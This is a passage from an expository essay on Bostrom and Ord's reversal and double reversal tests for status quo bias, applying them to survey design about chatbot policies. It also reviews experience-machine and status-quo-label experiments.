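The second reply, transition costs, carries over most directly. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, yet the cost of switching might outweigh the benefit. Someone who gives this reply can accept that another value would be better but think that changing to it costs too much. Bostrom and Ord observe that such costs occur once while the benefits continue, and that people tend to exaggerate the costs. If a shorter storage period costs a company $1 million to introduce and then saves it $200,000 a year, the change pays for itself in five years. As in the investment study, the question can state the cost.

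The third reply is that a change may offer a small gain but carry a slight chance of disaster. Suppose that making a chatbot less cautious about medical questions has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 1 and a 10% chance of a harm worth 20. The expected result is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it is better not to make the change. But uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains, and a respondent who rejects both directions needs this to be true of more caution as well as less. It may be true of both here, since extra caution can also do harm, for instance when someone with a serious symptom gets no useful answer. The reply is weaker if the company could reverse the change within a week.

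Bostrom and Ord add that people find it easier to picture losses than gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to acquire modern intelligence, with no way of foreseeing literature, music or science. The philosopher Steve Clarke is less sure that the tribe would have gained. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), he grants that more intelligent ancestors might have lived longer but sees no good reason to think they would have been happier. He also separates the harmful effects of an enhancement that works from the harm caused by a failed attempt at one. Respondents who mention risk can mean either. A ten-day limit might work as intended and still hamper fraud investigations, or faulty deletion software might wipe records that users wanted to keep.

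The last reply comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who exist now or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, there may be no moral reason to create more intelligent people, or to turn ourselves into radically different ones. Bostrom and Ord answer that nobody would take lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so people who refuse a slight increase still have to explain why. The person-affecting reply hardly applies to a survey about chatbots, because the people who will use the chatbot next year will exist whether the company keeps logs for 10 days or 30. Even a strict believer in this view has to count their interests.

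Fairness can also be a reason to reject a change in either direction, as Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote. If someone has an average level of welfare, making them either better or worse off increases inequality, so their current level is best for equality. The same is true of some AI behaviour. If a chatbot gives equal space to the two sides of a referendum, shifting the balance either way would favour one side, so a respondent has an obvious and sufficient reason to reject both changes.

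### When an answer changes after the test

Because the reversal test is meant to remove status quo bias, Bostrom and Ord also infer that the bias affected people's earlier judgments if their considered judgments change after they go through the test. In *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014) suggest turning this into an experiment, in which researchers would explain the reasoning behind the test to people who oppose cognitive enhancement and see whether they change their minds. If they do, there would be reason to think that the bias had contributed to their opposition.

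The inference assumes that the test changes answers only by removing bias, but answers can change for other reasons. Being asked "then why not less?" is uncomfortable, and a respondent who has just rejected both directions may feel cornered and pick one to avoid looking inconsistent. They may also guess that the researcher wants a different answer. Someone with no settled opinion might answer differently the second time even without the test.

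A comparison group deals with the last possibility. Suppose the researcher randomly splits the 700 people who kept the 30-day limit into two groups of 350. One group goes through the reversal test and then answers the original question again. The other spends the same time explaining its first answer, without considering the opposite change, before answering again. If 105 people switch in the first group and 63 in the second, the reversal itself accounts for about 42 switches. Without the second group, the researcher would have attributed all 105 to the reversal.

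Those 42 people might still have switched because they felt pressured. To check, the researcher could run the same test on a question where keeping the present value is clearly right. Respondents might read that a hospital uses a certain dose of a drug, and that trials found lower doses ineffective and higher ones harmful. They would then have to explain why the hospital should neither raise nor lower the dose. If many people abandon the correct dose, the test can make people change unbiased answers, and switches on the chat-log question deserve less weight.

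An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the person may be stubborn or may have a good reason. Caviola and colleagues accept that someone who consciously and stably values the status quo on reflection makes no mistake in preferring it, though they doubt that many people value it this way. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the test may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, which could mean that people are less biased about the economy, where they have more practice thinking about change. But practice could also just make people firmer in their views, including the biased ones.

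### Disputes over the burden of proof

Clarke thinks that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. Bostrom and Ord ask people to explain why changing the parameter cannot improve our position, yet they accept transition costs as a possible answer, and someone who cites those costs may agree that a different value would be better. A survey writer has to choose between asking "Why is 30 days best?" and "Why should the company not change it?". People worried only about transition costs can answer the second question but would seem unable to answer the first.

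Clarke also argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way to meet the burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. If he is right that their list of replies is incomplete, a researcher should not score explanations by matching them against the four replies on it. An open text box takes longer to analyse than a menu of reasons, but it lets respondents give a justification that nobody anticipated.

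The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects the whole approach. In *If and Then* (2007), he argues that Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human abilities are already at their best and endorsing enhancement. This is not quite fair, since the replies about cost and risk allow someone to refuse both. His complaint about the burden of proof has more force. People who call for action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but Bostrom and Ord expect a justification from those who decline to prepare for a technology that may never exist. Nordmann compares this to creationists who say that schools should teach their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

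Clarke thinks the comparison with creationists fails. Creationists want equal treatment for their view and are trying to escape a burden of their own, while biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution. Opponents of enhancement have no comparable evidence for Bostrom and Ord to avoid.

Much of Nordmann's case concerns speculation about remote technologies, so it doesn't apply to a ten-day storage limit, which a company could introduce next month. But his worry about the burden of proof does apply to respondents. An annotator has agreed to answer questions, not to defend a thesis, and a poor explanation may reflect only limited time or trouble with writing. A researcher who wants to call the judgment biased should have to supply the evidence.

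Nordmann also objects to treating a human being as a set of parameters that can be optimised separately. The same objection applies to company policies. Storing logs for ninety days with strict limits on who can read them might protect users better than storing them for ten days with no such limits. If the company has built its security around a 30-day limit, either raising or lowering that number alone could make things worse, even though a different combination of policies would be better. To find out whether this explains the answers, the survey could offer complete packages, such as 30 days under the present access rules and 60 days under tighter ones.

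### Questions that the test does not fit

The local-optimum argument needs a parameter with many possible values, so it does not apply to a yes-or-no question such as whether a chatbot may pretend to be human. If the current rule is no, the only possible change is to yes, and there is no opposite change to compare it with. It would also not be surprising if the current rule were the better one, since either option has an even chance of being better before anyone considers the merits. Some of these questions have a version with degrees. A survey could ask how often a chatbot should remind people that it is a machine, but a response to that would not necessarily answer the original question.

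Rights cause a different problem. Bostrom and Ord limit the test to consequences and set aside moral rules about what people may do to each other. Suppose a company never lets its staff read private conversations without consent, and a respondent wants to keep it that way. The respondent may think that reading them is wrong even when it would do some good, and so may not be claiming that zero is the most beneficial number to read. Zero is also the lowest possible number, so the survey can't ask about a change in the opposite direction. The survey should ask separately whether a change would be wrong and whether it would have bad results, and apply the test only to the second answer.

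As Bostrom and Ord note, the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. Someone can reasonably think that both three days and 300 days would be worse than 30, and still believe that 20 or 45 would be better. The researcher should therefore ask about small steps. But if the steps are only a day or two, most people will sensibly answer that it makes no difference. Asking about several distances, such as 25 and 35 days, then 20 and 40, then 10 and 50, shows how large a change must be before each respondent thinks it matters.

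## The double reversal test

Someone who rejects a change in either direction can often give a respectable reason, such as the cost of the change or the risk that it goes wrong. The simple reversal test offers researchers little help in judging whether that reason is good enough. Bostrom and Ord designed a longer version, the double reversal test, for such cases. It introduces an outside threat to the present value and later removes the threat.

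### The poisoned water

In Bostrom and Ord's thought experiment, a hazardous chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other source of water, and it will cause mild brain damage throughout the population. Scientists have developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel out the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people clearly should take the therapy.

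Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and people's brains will gradually recover. Because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless somebody intervenes. They could keep their intelligence at its current level by pouring more poison into the water or having brain surgery, which Bostrom and Ord call absurd.

If intelligence starts at 100, the poison alone might lower it to 90. The therapy keeps it at 100, and it rises to 110 when the poisoning ends. A population that took the therapy with clean water would also reach 110. So anyone who would let intelligence rise to 110 when the poison fades has reason to think that taking the therapy today, without any poison, would also be good.

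The general form of the test starts with someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a parameter would have bad overall consequences. The researcher describes a natural factor that threatens to move the parameter one way, and asks whether it would be good to intervene to counterbalance it. If the person says yes, the researcher asks whether it would be good to reverse the intervention later, when the factor is about to vanish. If the person says no, Bostrom and Ord see "a strong prima facie case" for making the same intervention even without the threat. A prima facie case holds unless someone gives a good reason against it.

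Bostrom and Ord point out that people can think of the status quo as either the present value of the parameter or the default, which is what happens if nobody acts. A person who refuses a change could be attached to either, and the poison example separates the two. When the poison arrives, people have to act to keep intelligence at 100, and when it leaves, they have to act again to stop intelligence from rising. Someone who cared only about the present value would take the therapy and later add poison. Most people would refuse to add poison, so they need some other reason for turning down the therapy in the first place.

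Bostrom and Ord suggest asking similar questions of people who oppose longer lives. If an environmental hazard were about to shorten people's healthy years, it might be good to offset it by slowing ageing. If the hazard then went away, it would be strange to take up heavy smoking to keep lives at their old length. They also consider a treatment that only the wealthy can afford. A critic who fears inequality might let wealthy people use it to offset brain damage, and would probably not want them to inject themselves with a neurotoxin once the damage wore off. That critic has accepted the extra inequality and should explain why it is a decisive objection to the treatment when there is no damage to offset.

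### Which costs and risks the test takes into account

Bostrom and Ord say that the final judgment already accounts for possible replies to the simple test, including transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics. If a more intelligent population would need new school curricula and harder games, it would need them in the poisoning scenario too, so someone who still refuses to add poison has accepted those costs. The same goes for the unknown dangers of a more intelligent society and the worry that people might turn into someone else.

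This works for costs and risks that come with the new value, but not for those that come with the intervention itself. By the time the poison fades, people have paid for the therapy and lived with it for years without harm. Someone deciding about the therapy today still has to pay for it and risk being harmed by it. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming the therapy is safe and affordable. A survey about a real policy has to tell respondents if it makes the same assumption.

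A little algebra shows how much the assumption matters. Let g be the net benefit of moving from the present value to the new one, after subtracting any cost of adjusting to it. Let c be the cost of making the change and u the cost of undoing it. It is reasonable to refuse the change now if g is less than c, and reasonable to refuse to undo it later if g is greater than −u. Both refusals are reasonable together whenever:

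−u < g < c

If neither making nor undoing the change has a downside of its own, a person can consistently refuse both only if they think the old and new values are equally good (a net benefit of g = 0). Otherwise, they would have to think the new value both better and worse than the old one. But if each step has a downside of 5, any g between −5 and 5 fits. A person could then think the new value slightly better or slightly worse than the old one and consistently refuse both times.

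The philosopher Christian Weidemann made a related objection in 2009. He thinks the double reversal test is sometimes useful but can confuse the issue, because the practical question about many enhancements may be whether their benefits justify the transition costs. The test cannot settle that question, because in its story people have already borne those costs. It can still show what a respondent objects to. Someone who says that higher intelligence would be bad for society, and then welcomes it when the poison fades, was not really objecting to the cost of the therapy.

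The claim about person-affecting ethics is also limited, because the therapy in the story changes people who already exist. Accepting the therapy gives little evidence about whether there is a reason to create more intelligent people in place of others.

### Three questions about one chatbot

The test can become three survey questions about a single parameter. Suppose a chatbot fully answers 70 of every 100 health questions and only refers the user to a doctor for the other 30. The researcher could ask:

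- Change now: "Would it be good to retrain the chatbot so that it fully answers 80 of every 100 health questions?"
- Offset: "A fault in another company's software will soon block ten of the 70 full answers. Nobody can repair it yet. Permanently retraining the chatbot to answer ten more questions of the same kind would keep the total at 70. Should the company do this?"
- Undo: "The company retrained the chatbot. The fault is now about to disappear, and the chatbot will then fully answer 80 of every 100 questions. Should the company retrain it again to bring the total back to 70?"

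The test flags the answers no, yes, no. A respondent who gives these answers won't raise the total to 80, but will act to stop it falling to 60 and will accept 80 if the repair produces it. A separate question about lowering the total is unnecessary because a yes to the offset question implies that the respondent considers 60 worse than 70.

The threat should be accidental. If a new law cut the number of full answers, respondents might infer that lawmakers had found some of them dangerous. If a competitor caused the fault on purpose, respondents might support the retraining just to thwart the competitor. The chatbot must also end up in the same state by either route. If the fault had blocked answers about diet but the retraining added answers about drug doses, a respondent could object to the topic of the new answers rather than to their number.

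Other combinations of answers can be just as informative:

| Change now | Offset | Undo | Likely view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 80 is acceptable once it arrives but not as a proposal: flagged |
| No | Yes | Yes | 70 is better than both 60 and 80 |
| No | No | No | The differences are too small to act on, or the company should leave things alone |
| No | No | Yes | Fewer full answers would be better |
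| Yes | Yes | No | More full answers would be better |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to reconcile, perhaps because the respondent misread a question |

Bostrom and Ord's example about height illustrates the second row. Buildings and clothes suit people at their current height, so if something threatened to make people shorter, there might be a reason to prevent it with growth hormone. If the threat went away, there might be a reason to stop taking the hormone so that people did not grow taller than before. The test supports the status quo here because both actions protect the present height. Bostrom and Ord add that the example is not realistic, because rising average height is a welcome sign of better nutrition and its inconvenience would never justify the medical risks of stopping it.

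A respondent who gives these answers about the chatbot may believe that the next ten health questions are too risky to answer without a doctor. That belief might be wrong, but it is a stable reason to prefer 70 to 80, however the chatbot would reach 80.

The researcher must also decide whether to ask everyone all three questions. Doing so identifies which people give the flagged pattern, but respondents may notice how the questions are connected and adjust their last answer to match their first. Someone who has just opposed 80 may feel obliged to undo it, which would hide the pattern. Asking half the sample the undo question first would show how much the order matters.

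Three randomly chosen groups could instead answer one question each. Suppose 70% of the first group reject the change now, 80% of the second would offset the fault, and 75% of the third would not undo the retraining. If the groups are alike, at least 25% of people would give the flagged pattern when asked each question separately, since 70 + 80 + 75 − 200 = 25. The true share could be as high as 70%. This design gives a range for the whole population but can't identify which annotators give the pattern.

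### Other explanations for "no, yes, no"

Cost is the easiest rival explanation to check. As with the chat logs, the researcher can state the cost, here by telling a random half of respondents that each round of retraining is free and has passed the same safety tests. The researcher can then check whether fewer of them give the flagged pattern than in the other half.

Keeping the change is also an omission in the undo question, because the company has to act to return to 70 but only has to wait to reach 80. Someone may think 80 is slightly worse than 70 and still believe that a company should not intervene over a small difference. The same person could support the offset because a fall to 60 would be serious. In the algebra above, reluctance to act has the same effect as increasing both c and u, so a wider range of views fits the flagged pattern. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difference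 between acting and allowing may matter morally, but doubt that it makes a decisive difference to the consequences.

A second version of the undo question could reverse the default by describing the retraining as an update that expires on the day of the repair unless the company renews it. The company would then have to act to reach 80, and doing nothing would return the chatbot to 70. If most respondents would renew the update, they probably think 80 is better. If most would let it expire, their earlier refusal to undo the retraining probably came from a preference for inaction.

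Habit might also make a difference. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people would get used to the therapy during the years of poisoning, and so feel less discomfort when its effects finally showed. They think a large effect is unlikely, and "utterly implausible" as a sufficient reason to oppose enhancement. It is hard to be as confident about software. Users would have seen only 70 full answers throughout the fault, so they could not have got used to 80, but the company's staff would have had time to learn how the retrained model behaves. The survey could tell some respondents that the fault lasts a week and others that it lasts two years. If many more respondents keep the change when the fault is longer, familiarity or experience is part of the explanation.

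The last rival explanation is fear of setting a precedent. A respondent may worry that raising the total to 80 without an emergency would encourage the company to go to 90 and then to 100, whereas repairing the effects of a fault would not. Bostrom and Ord reply that the objector has to show that a direct change would be significantly more likely to lead to further changes than an offset followed by a natural rise, and that those further changes would be bad.

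Bostrom and Ord then imagine repeating the test. A series of disasters releases nerve poisons, people offset each one with a new therapy, and intelligence rises each time a poison fades. By the end, it is far above today's level. They ask whether people should at any point have left the damage alone or prevented the recovery. If not, there is much less reason to fear further steps, because those steps were good.

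Many people may find no such point for intelligence, but there probably is one for the chatbot. A second fault would raise the total from 80 to 90, and a third would raise it to 100, where the chatbot would be answering questions that need a doctor. A respondent who would keep 80 and 90 but undo 100 probably prefers a number nearer 90 than 70, which is more useful to know than a single flag. But a respondent could accept each step only because it was small and required no action, so the researcher should finish by asking whether the last number the respondent accepted is better than the starting one.

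### Experiments with reversed scenarios

No published experiment appears to have used the full double reversal test on respondents. A decade after Bostrom and Ord's article, philosophers had apparently not applied it in print either. The closest experiments reverse the starting point of a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, unaware that it wasn't real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself.

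People might refuse to enter the experience machine because they value reality, or because they are attached to the life they have. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Adam Kolber proposed separating these motives in 1994 by asking whether people would leave the machine if they were already in it. EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this method, which swaps the roles of two options, from both of Bostrom and Ord's tests. For example, someone thinking of moving to a new city imagines already living there and asks whether they would move back. The method doesn't need a parameter that can go up or down, so it can also suit yes-or-no questions.

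In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 students to imagine that their lives so far had taken place in such a machine, and to say whether they wanted to disconnect. He gave each of three versions of the question to 24 students. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed, and when the question didn't describe the real life, 46% did. De Brigard concluded that people dislike abandoning the life they have known, whether or not it is real.

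The prison version is weak evidence for this, since almost anyone would avoid prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless presents that version's result, that only 13% chose reality, as the main finding. The Monaco version is more striking, but it had 24 students, so a true figure of 50% could appear as anything from about 30% to 70% by chance.

The reversed scenario also has a bias. Rowland observes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that De Brigard removed any status quo bias in favour of reality by making the machine the status quo, which could bias people towards the machine instead. Dan Weijers makes a similar complaint in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Neither starting point gives an unbiased answer, but a difference between people's answers in the two scenarios can reveal an effect of the status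 quo if nothing else changes.

In practice, other things often do change. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a reversed scenario in which a visitor to reality finds it slightly dull and learns that nearly all their friends and family are in machines or do not exist. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in this version than in Nozick's, and attributes this to status quo bias, but leaving the machine would also mean losing one's friends.

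Weijers later tried to remove the status quo from the question. Respondents had to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had enjoyed the machine far more. Of 82 people, 54.5% recommended the machine, whereas 16% of the 79 people given Nozick's original scenario would plug in. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of this gap of about 40 points to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and only 12 to neutralising the status quo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards choosing for a stranger as another way of reducing status quo bias, which would raise the bias's possible share to 24 points. Even then, a researcher who compared only the first and last versions would have overestimated the effect of status quo bias.

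Rowland kept Boris but made the two lives equally enjoyable, and 73 of 81 respondents then recommended reality. Many of the people who chose Weijers's machine may therefore have valued reality but valued the extra pleasure more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's study badly flawed because respondents could not say that the two lives were equally good. That is a real omission, but Rowland asked respondents to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. If most respondents had been indifferent, their answers should also have split more evenly.

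Relationships may also explain part of the earlier results. The philosopher Basil Smith had argued that people in reversed scenarios might stay in the machine to avoid losing those they know. Weijers tested the idea by giving 140 American adults a tidied version of Nozick's question, and 42% accepted a place in a machine. In another survey, 101 people read the same story, except that their family and friends had all moved into separate machines and could no longer be reached, and 68% accepted. People in both surveys started in reality, so status quo bias towards a real life cannot explain the 26-point difference.

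The 42% figure also casts doubt on the earlier comparison, because it is close to the 46% of De Brigard's students who stayed in the machine when they knew nothing about their real lives. The samples and wording differ too much for an exact comparison, but flaws in Nozick's original story may have caused part of the apparent effect of reversing the scenario. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends the reversed scenario as support for the role of cognitive biases, and lists risk aversion alongside status quo bias.

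Expertise seems to give little protection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study in which Guido Löhr gave several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and non-philosophers. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Specialists hired to label preference data may therefore still need to see more than one version of a question.

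The three chatbot questions depend on respondents accepting what the story tells them, and these studies also show that some may not. In Weijers's test of Nozick's original, about a third of those who refused to plug in had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Respondents may likewise doubt that retraining is free or that the fault will disappear. A short check after each question, such as "In this story, how much would it cost to retrain the chatbot again?", would catch people who missed the detail, but the researcher has to ask separately whether they believed it.

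## Changing which option is described as current

The double reversal test requires respondents to follow a story through several stages. A simpler test changes only a sentence of background. Randomly assigned groups choose among the same options, but each group reads that a different option is currently in place.

Suppose a survey describes an invented company whose chatbot answers medical questions. Under rule A the chatbot gives a safety warning before each answer, and under rule B it gives the warning afterwards. Respondents in one arm read that the company currently follows rule A, and those in a second arm read that it currently follows rule B. Those in a third arm read that the company is about to launch the chatbot and has no rule yet. If respondents favor rule A more in the first arm than in the second, by more than chance would explain, the description of the current rule must have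 caused the difference, because the arms are otherwise the same.

An invented company works better than a famous one, because people who know a real company's rule will disbelieve at least one version of the question. Unlike the reversal test, the design also works for yes-or-no questions.

### The first experiments and their replication

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about imaginary decisions, including the investment question that Bostrom and Ord cite. A question with four options had one neutral version and four others, each describing a different option as the status quo. No student saw two versions of the same question.

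One question asked how a national commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When students read that 70% currently went to cars and 30% to roads, 52% of them kept that split. It was chosen by 18% in a neutral version, which described no split as current, and by 16% when a different split was current. In 46 of the questionnaire's 66 comparisons of this kind, students chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when it was an alternative to the status quo.

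Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations:

share when current = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share when another option is current = 0.83 × neutral share

By their estimate, two election candidates who would otherwise tie would finish at about 59% to 41% if one were the incumbent. In their equations, the gap between the two positions is 17 points for every option, however popular it is. In the raw results, five options in the four-option questions had less than 10% support in the neutral version, and their gaps were only 4 to 14 points. A researcher who subtracted 17 points from every current option would overcorrect the unpopular ones.

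The design also works when the answer is a number. Students playing a water commissioner had to decide how much water a town should get during a drought. When they read that the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, their average answers were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. But any number people read can pull their estimates towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. A survey about how long to keep chat logs could test for this with an extra arm that mentions 30 days as the rule at an unrelated company. If the figure pulled answers as strongly in that arm as when it was described as the current rule, its being current would not explain the pull.

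In discussions afterwards, most students accepted that the group had favoured the status quo, but they seemed unaware that they might have done so themselves. Asking annotators whether a label influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal who was influenced.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the status quo first when there was one, so some of its advantage may have come from its position. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of their questions with American online workers and put the options in random order. In the first round, 311 people answered two of the questions, and a year later 316 people answered all four. The researchers registered their plans in advance. They estimated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

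The replication supported the status quo effect in three of the four scenarios. The effect was clearest for the safety budget, where the odds of choosing a given split (the share who chose it divided by the share who did not) were at least about two and a half times as high in both rounds when that split was described as current as when another was. The ratios ranged from 1.7 to 3.2 for investments and from 1.8 to 4.9 for jobs at different colleges, although some of these differences could have been due to chance.

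The fourth scenario was about the colour of a new car. In 1988, students were more likely to choose each of the four colours when the dealer had that colour ready for them. Xiao and colleagues found no such difference in the first round, and only for two colours in the second. This matters because a preference for an arbitrary car colour would be one of the plainest examples of status quo bias.

Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons. People usually know which colours they like, and changing the order would cost them almost nothing. The buyer had not chosen the available colour, and it had been on offer for only two days. The replication could not test these explanations, but the first fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that the status quo effect was weaker among people with stronger preferences. If that holds for annotators, describing an option as current will matter most on questions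 they have never thought about, such as where a chatbot should put its warnings.

The replication may have strengthened the effect by requiring people in the status quo arms to say correctly what the status quo was before they saw the options. This showed that they had read the description, but it also drew their attention to the detail under study. A researcher who wants to know how a passing mention of current practice affects annotators should ask that question after annotators have chosen.

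### Separating the label from the rest of the wording

The neutral version of the budget question offered choices such as "Allocate 70% to auto safety and 30% to highway safety." In the status quo version, the same choice became "Maintain present budget amounts for the programs", and the others were described as decreasing one programme's budget and increasing the other's. People might have kept the current split because it was current, or because they disliked the word "decrease".

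A stricter version keeps the wording of the options the same and labels one of them as current. In 2010 the psychologists Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel reported that the label alone can make an option more attractive, an effect they called "status quo label bias" and distinguished from loss aversion. For the chatbot, the researcher could print both rules in full in every arm and add "(current rule)" to one of them.

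Even a bare "current" label gives respondents an option to compare the others with. Schütz, Busch and Sonntag (2023), in *Systematically analysing the acceptability of pig farming systems*, asked 1,038 Germans to rate ways of housing pigs, randomly giving them either free-range farming or indoor pens with slatted floors as the reference system. People given the free-range reference rated acceptability higher overall. The survey varied the point of comparison without changing which system was said to be current. The groups also read about different trade-offs, described as advantages over free-range farming or as disadvantages compared with slatted floors, so the reference system may not explain the whole difference. A chatbot survey could include an arm that introduces rule A first, as "one rule the company is considering". If this raised support for A as much as calling it current did, the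 comparison alone could explain the label's effect.

Whether an arrangement already exists can also affect how good people judge it to be. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), the psychologists Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall told students about a degree requirement at their university and a possible alternative, and varied which one they said was in place. The students rated a requirement more favourably when it was described as the existing one. Tasks like this are useful for studying judgments of merit because the researcher can say that any change will come too late to affect current students, so respondents have no personal disruption to avoid.

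### Preferences and standards of proof

*Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen, 2024) adapted the degree task to measure something else. In its first study, 137 students read about a requirement of either 32 or 38 credit hours in the main subject. Some read that the university required 32 and was considering 38, and others read the reverse. A third group read that the university was planning a new programme with no requirement yet, and that its existing programmes used both figures.

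Everyone then rated how much justification it would take to use each requirement, by agreeing or disagreeing on a scale from 1 to 9 with statements such as "Strong reasons would be needed to use the requirement of 32 credit hours." They also said which requirement was good, right and "the way things ought to be".

The average standard of justification was 6.36 for a requirement that would be a change, 5.34 for one already in place, and 5.56 for the new programme. The gap of about one point between changing and keeping was far larger than chance would produce. But the students' preference between 32 and 38 hours hardly differed across the three conditions. On a scale from 1 (for 32) to 9 (for 38), the averages ranged from 5.12 to 5.50, and chance could easily explain the differences.

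A survey that asked only about justification would therefore have found a clear status quo effect, while one that asked only which requirement was better would have found none. Annotators who pick the better of two answers are giving a preference, but reviewers who decide whether there is enough evidence to change a chatbot's rules are applying a standard of proof. A developer who finds no status quo effect in the annotators' choices learns little about the reviewers' decisions.

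The question itself may partly explain the unchanged preferences. Students with a requirement already in place read an argument for changing it, either that moving to 38 hours would give students more expertise or that moving to 32 would give them broader knowledge. These arguments could have cancelled out a pull towards the status quo.

Blanchar and colleagues found that the standard for the new programme was close to the standard for an existing requirement, and they conclude that people raise the standard for change instead of lowering it for the status quo. But they acknowledge that students may have seen both options for the new programme as versions of the status quo, since other programmes already used them. In that case, the new programme's 5.56 is not a neutral baseline, and the comparison can't show whether the standard rises for change or falls for the status quo. A chatbot survey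 could use two arms without a current rule, one in which other companies already use both rules and one in which nobody has tried either.

Preferences also shifted in the next two studies. In the second, 111 students considered two city council candidates, Mike Dever and Matt Petty, one of whom was randomly described as the incumbent. The standard was 6.05 for switching to the challenger and 4.98 for keeping the incumbent. Preferences averaged 5.23 when Petty was the incumbent and 4.48 when Dever was, on a scale where 9 meant strongest support for Petty.

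The students also picked five questions from a list of 12 to have answered. On average, they put 2.88 to the challenger and 2.12 to the incumbent. They did not favour questions likely to flatter the incumbent or embarrass the challenger, so the researchers think they were scrutinising the challenger more closely rather than simply looking for support for the incumbent. The researchers also write that students with higher standards for the challenger asked him more questions, but the correlation in their table has the opposite sign, so that link is uncertain.

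In the third study, 130 students read that their city either allowed or prohibited billboards. The law actually prohibited them, but neighbouring areas had billboards, so the students could not be sure from memory. They again set a higher standard for changing the law (5.87) than for keeping it (4.74). They then saw a summary of evidence in eight categories. In two of the conditions, four categories supported one law, two supported the other and two were neutral. In the mixed condition, each law had three categories in its favour. The students rated how far the evidence justified each decision:

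| Evidence | Keeping the law | Changing the law |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the current law | 6.23 | 4.19 |
| Mixed | 5.95 | 4.95 |
| Favours the alternative | 4.89 | 5.28 |

When the evidence favoured the current law, students thought it clearly justified keeping that law. When equally strong evidence favoured the alternative, they thought it justified keeping and changing the law about equally, and the small difference could have been due to chance. They took mixed evidence as support for whichever law was in force. A developer could see the same pattern if it asked reviewers whether a set of test results justified a new rule.

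Across seven samples totaling 535 people, the standard for change was higher by an average of 0.69 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for psychology. All the samples were American students, and the researchers did not register the studies in advance. The higher standard is not necessarily a mistake, since respondents may be considering the downsides of making a change.

### How many people follow the label?

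In the medical chatbot example, suppose 70% of respondents choose rule A when A is described as current, and 50% choose it when B is. The status quo effect is the difference, 20 percentage points. This compares two opposite labels, so it will usually be larger than the difference between a labelled arm and an arm with no label. Researchers should report which comparison they made.

The economists Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what can be inferred from two figures like these when each person sees only one version. Their method assumes that the label never pushes anyone away from the current option. Three kinds of respondent are then possible:

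| Respondent | Choice when A is current | Choice when B is current | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers A | A | A | 50% |
| Always prefers B | B | B | 30% |
| Follows the label | A | B | 20% |

The 50% who choose A when B is current must always prefer A, and the 30% who choose B when A is current must always prefer B. The remaining 20% choose whichever option is described as current. Among the 80% whose choice doesn't depend on the description, 62.5% (50 out of 80) prefer A.

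The calculation gives the size of each group but does not always show which group a person belongs to. In the arm where A is current, 70 of every 100 people choose A. Fifty of them would have chosen it anyway and 20 followed the label, but their answers are identical. Someone who chose A in that arm therefore has a 29% chance of being a label follower (20 out of 70). Someone who chose B was, under the assumption, not following the label.

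A researcher could identify the people who switch by showing everyone both versions, but would need to vary the order, as with the double reversal test.

The assumption that nobody moves away from the current option can also fail. Some people may distrust the company and choose whichever rule it does not use. If 10% do this, the same results require 30% to follow the label, with 40% always preferring A and 20% always preferring B. The 10% offset part of the 30%, so the gap is still 20 points. At the extreme, 30% could move away from the label and 50% towards it, leaving only 20% who choose the same rule both times. The measured 20 points is therefore the smallest possible share of label followers, and the true share may be much larger.

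The assumption also affects the estimate of how many respondents prefer A. If it holds, and people who choose the same rule both times prefer that rule, between 50% and 70% of all respondents prefer A. The range is wide because the label followers' choices do not show which rule they would prefer. Without the assumption, Goldin and Reck's limits widen to 20% and 100%. Most respondents could then prefer B, even though B did not win a majority in either arm.

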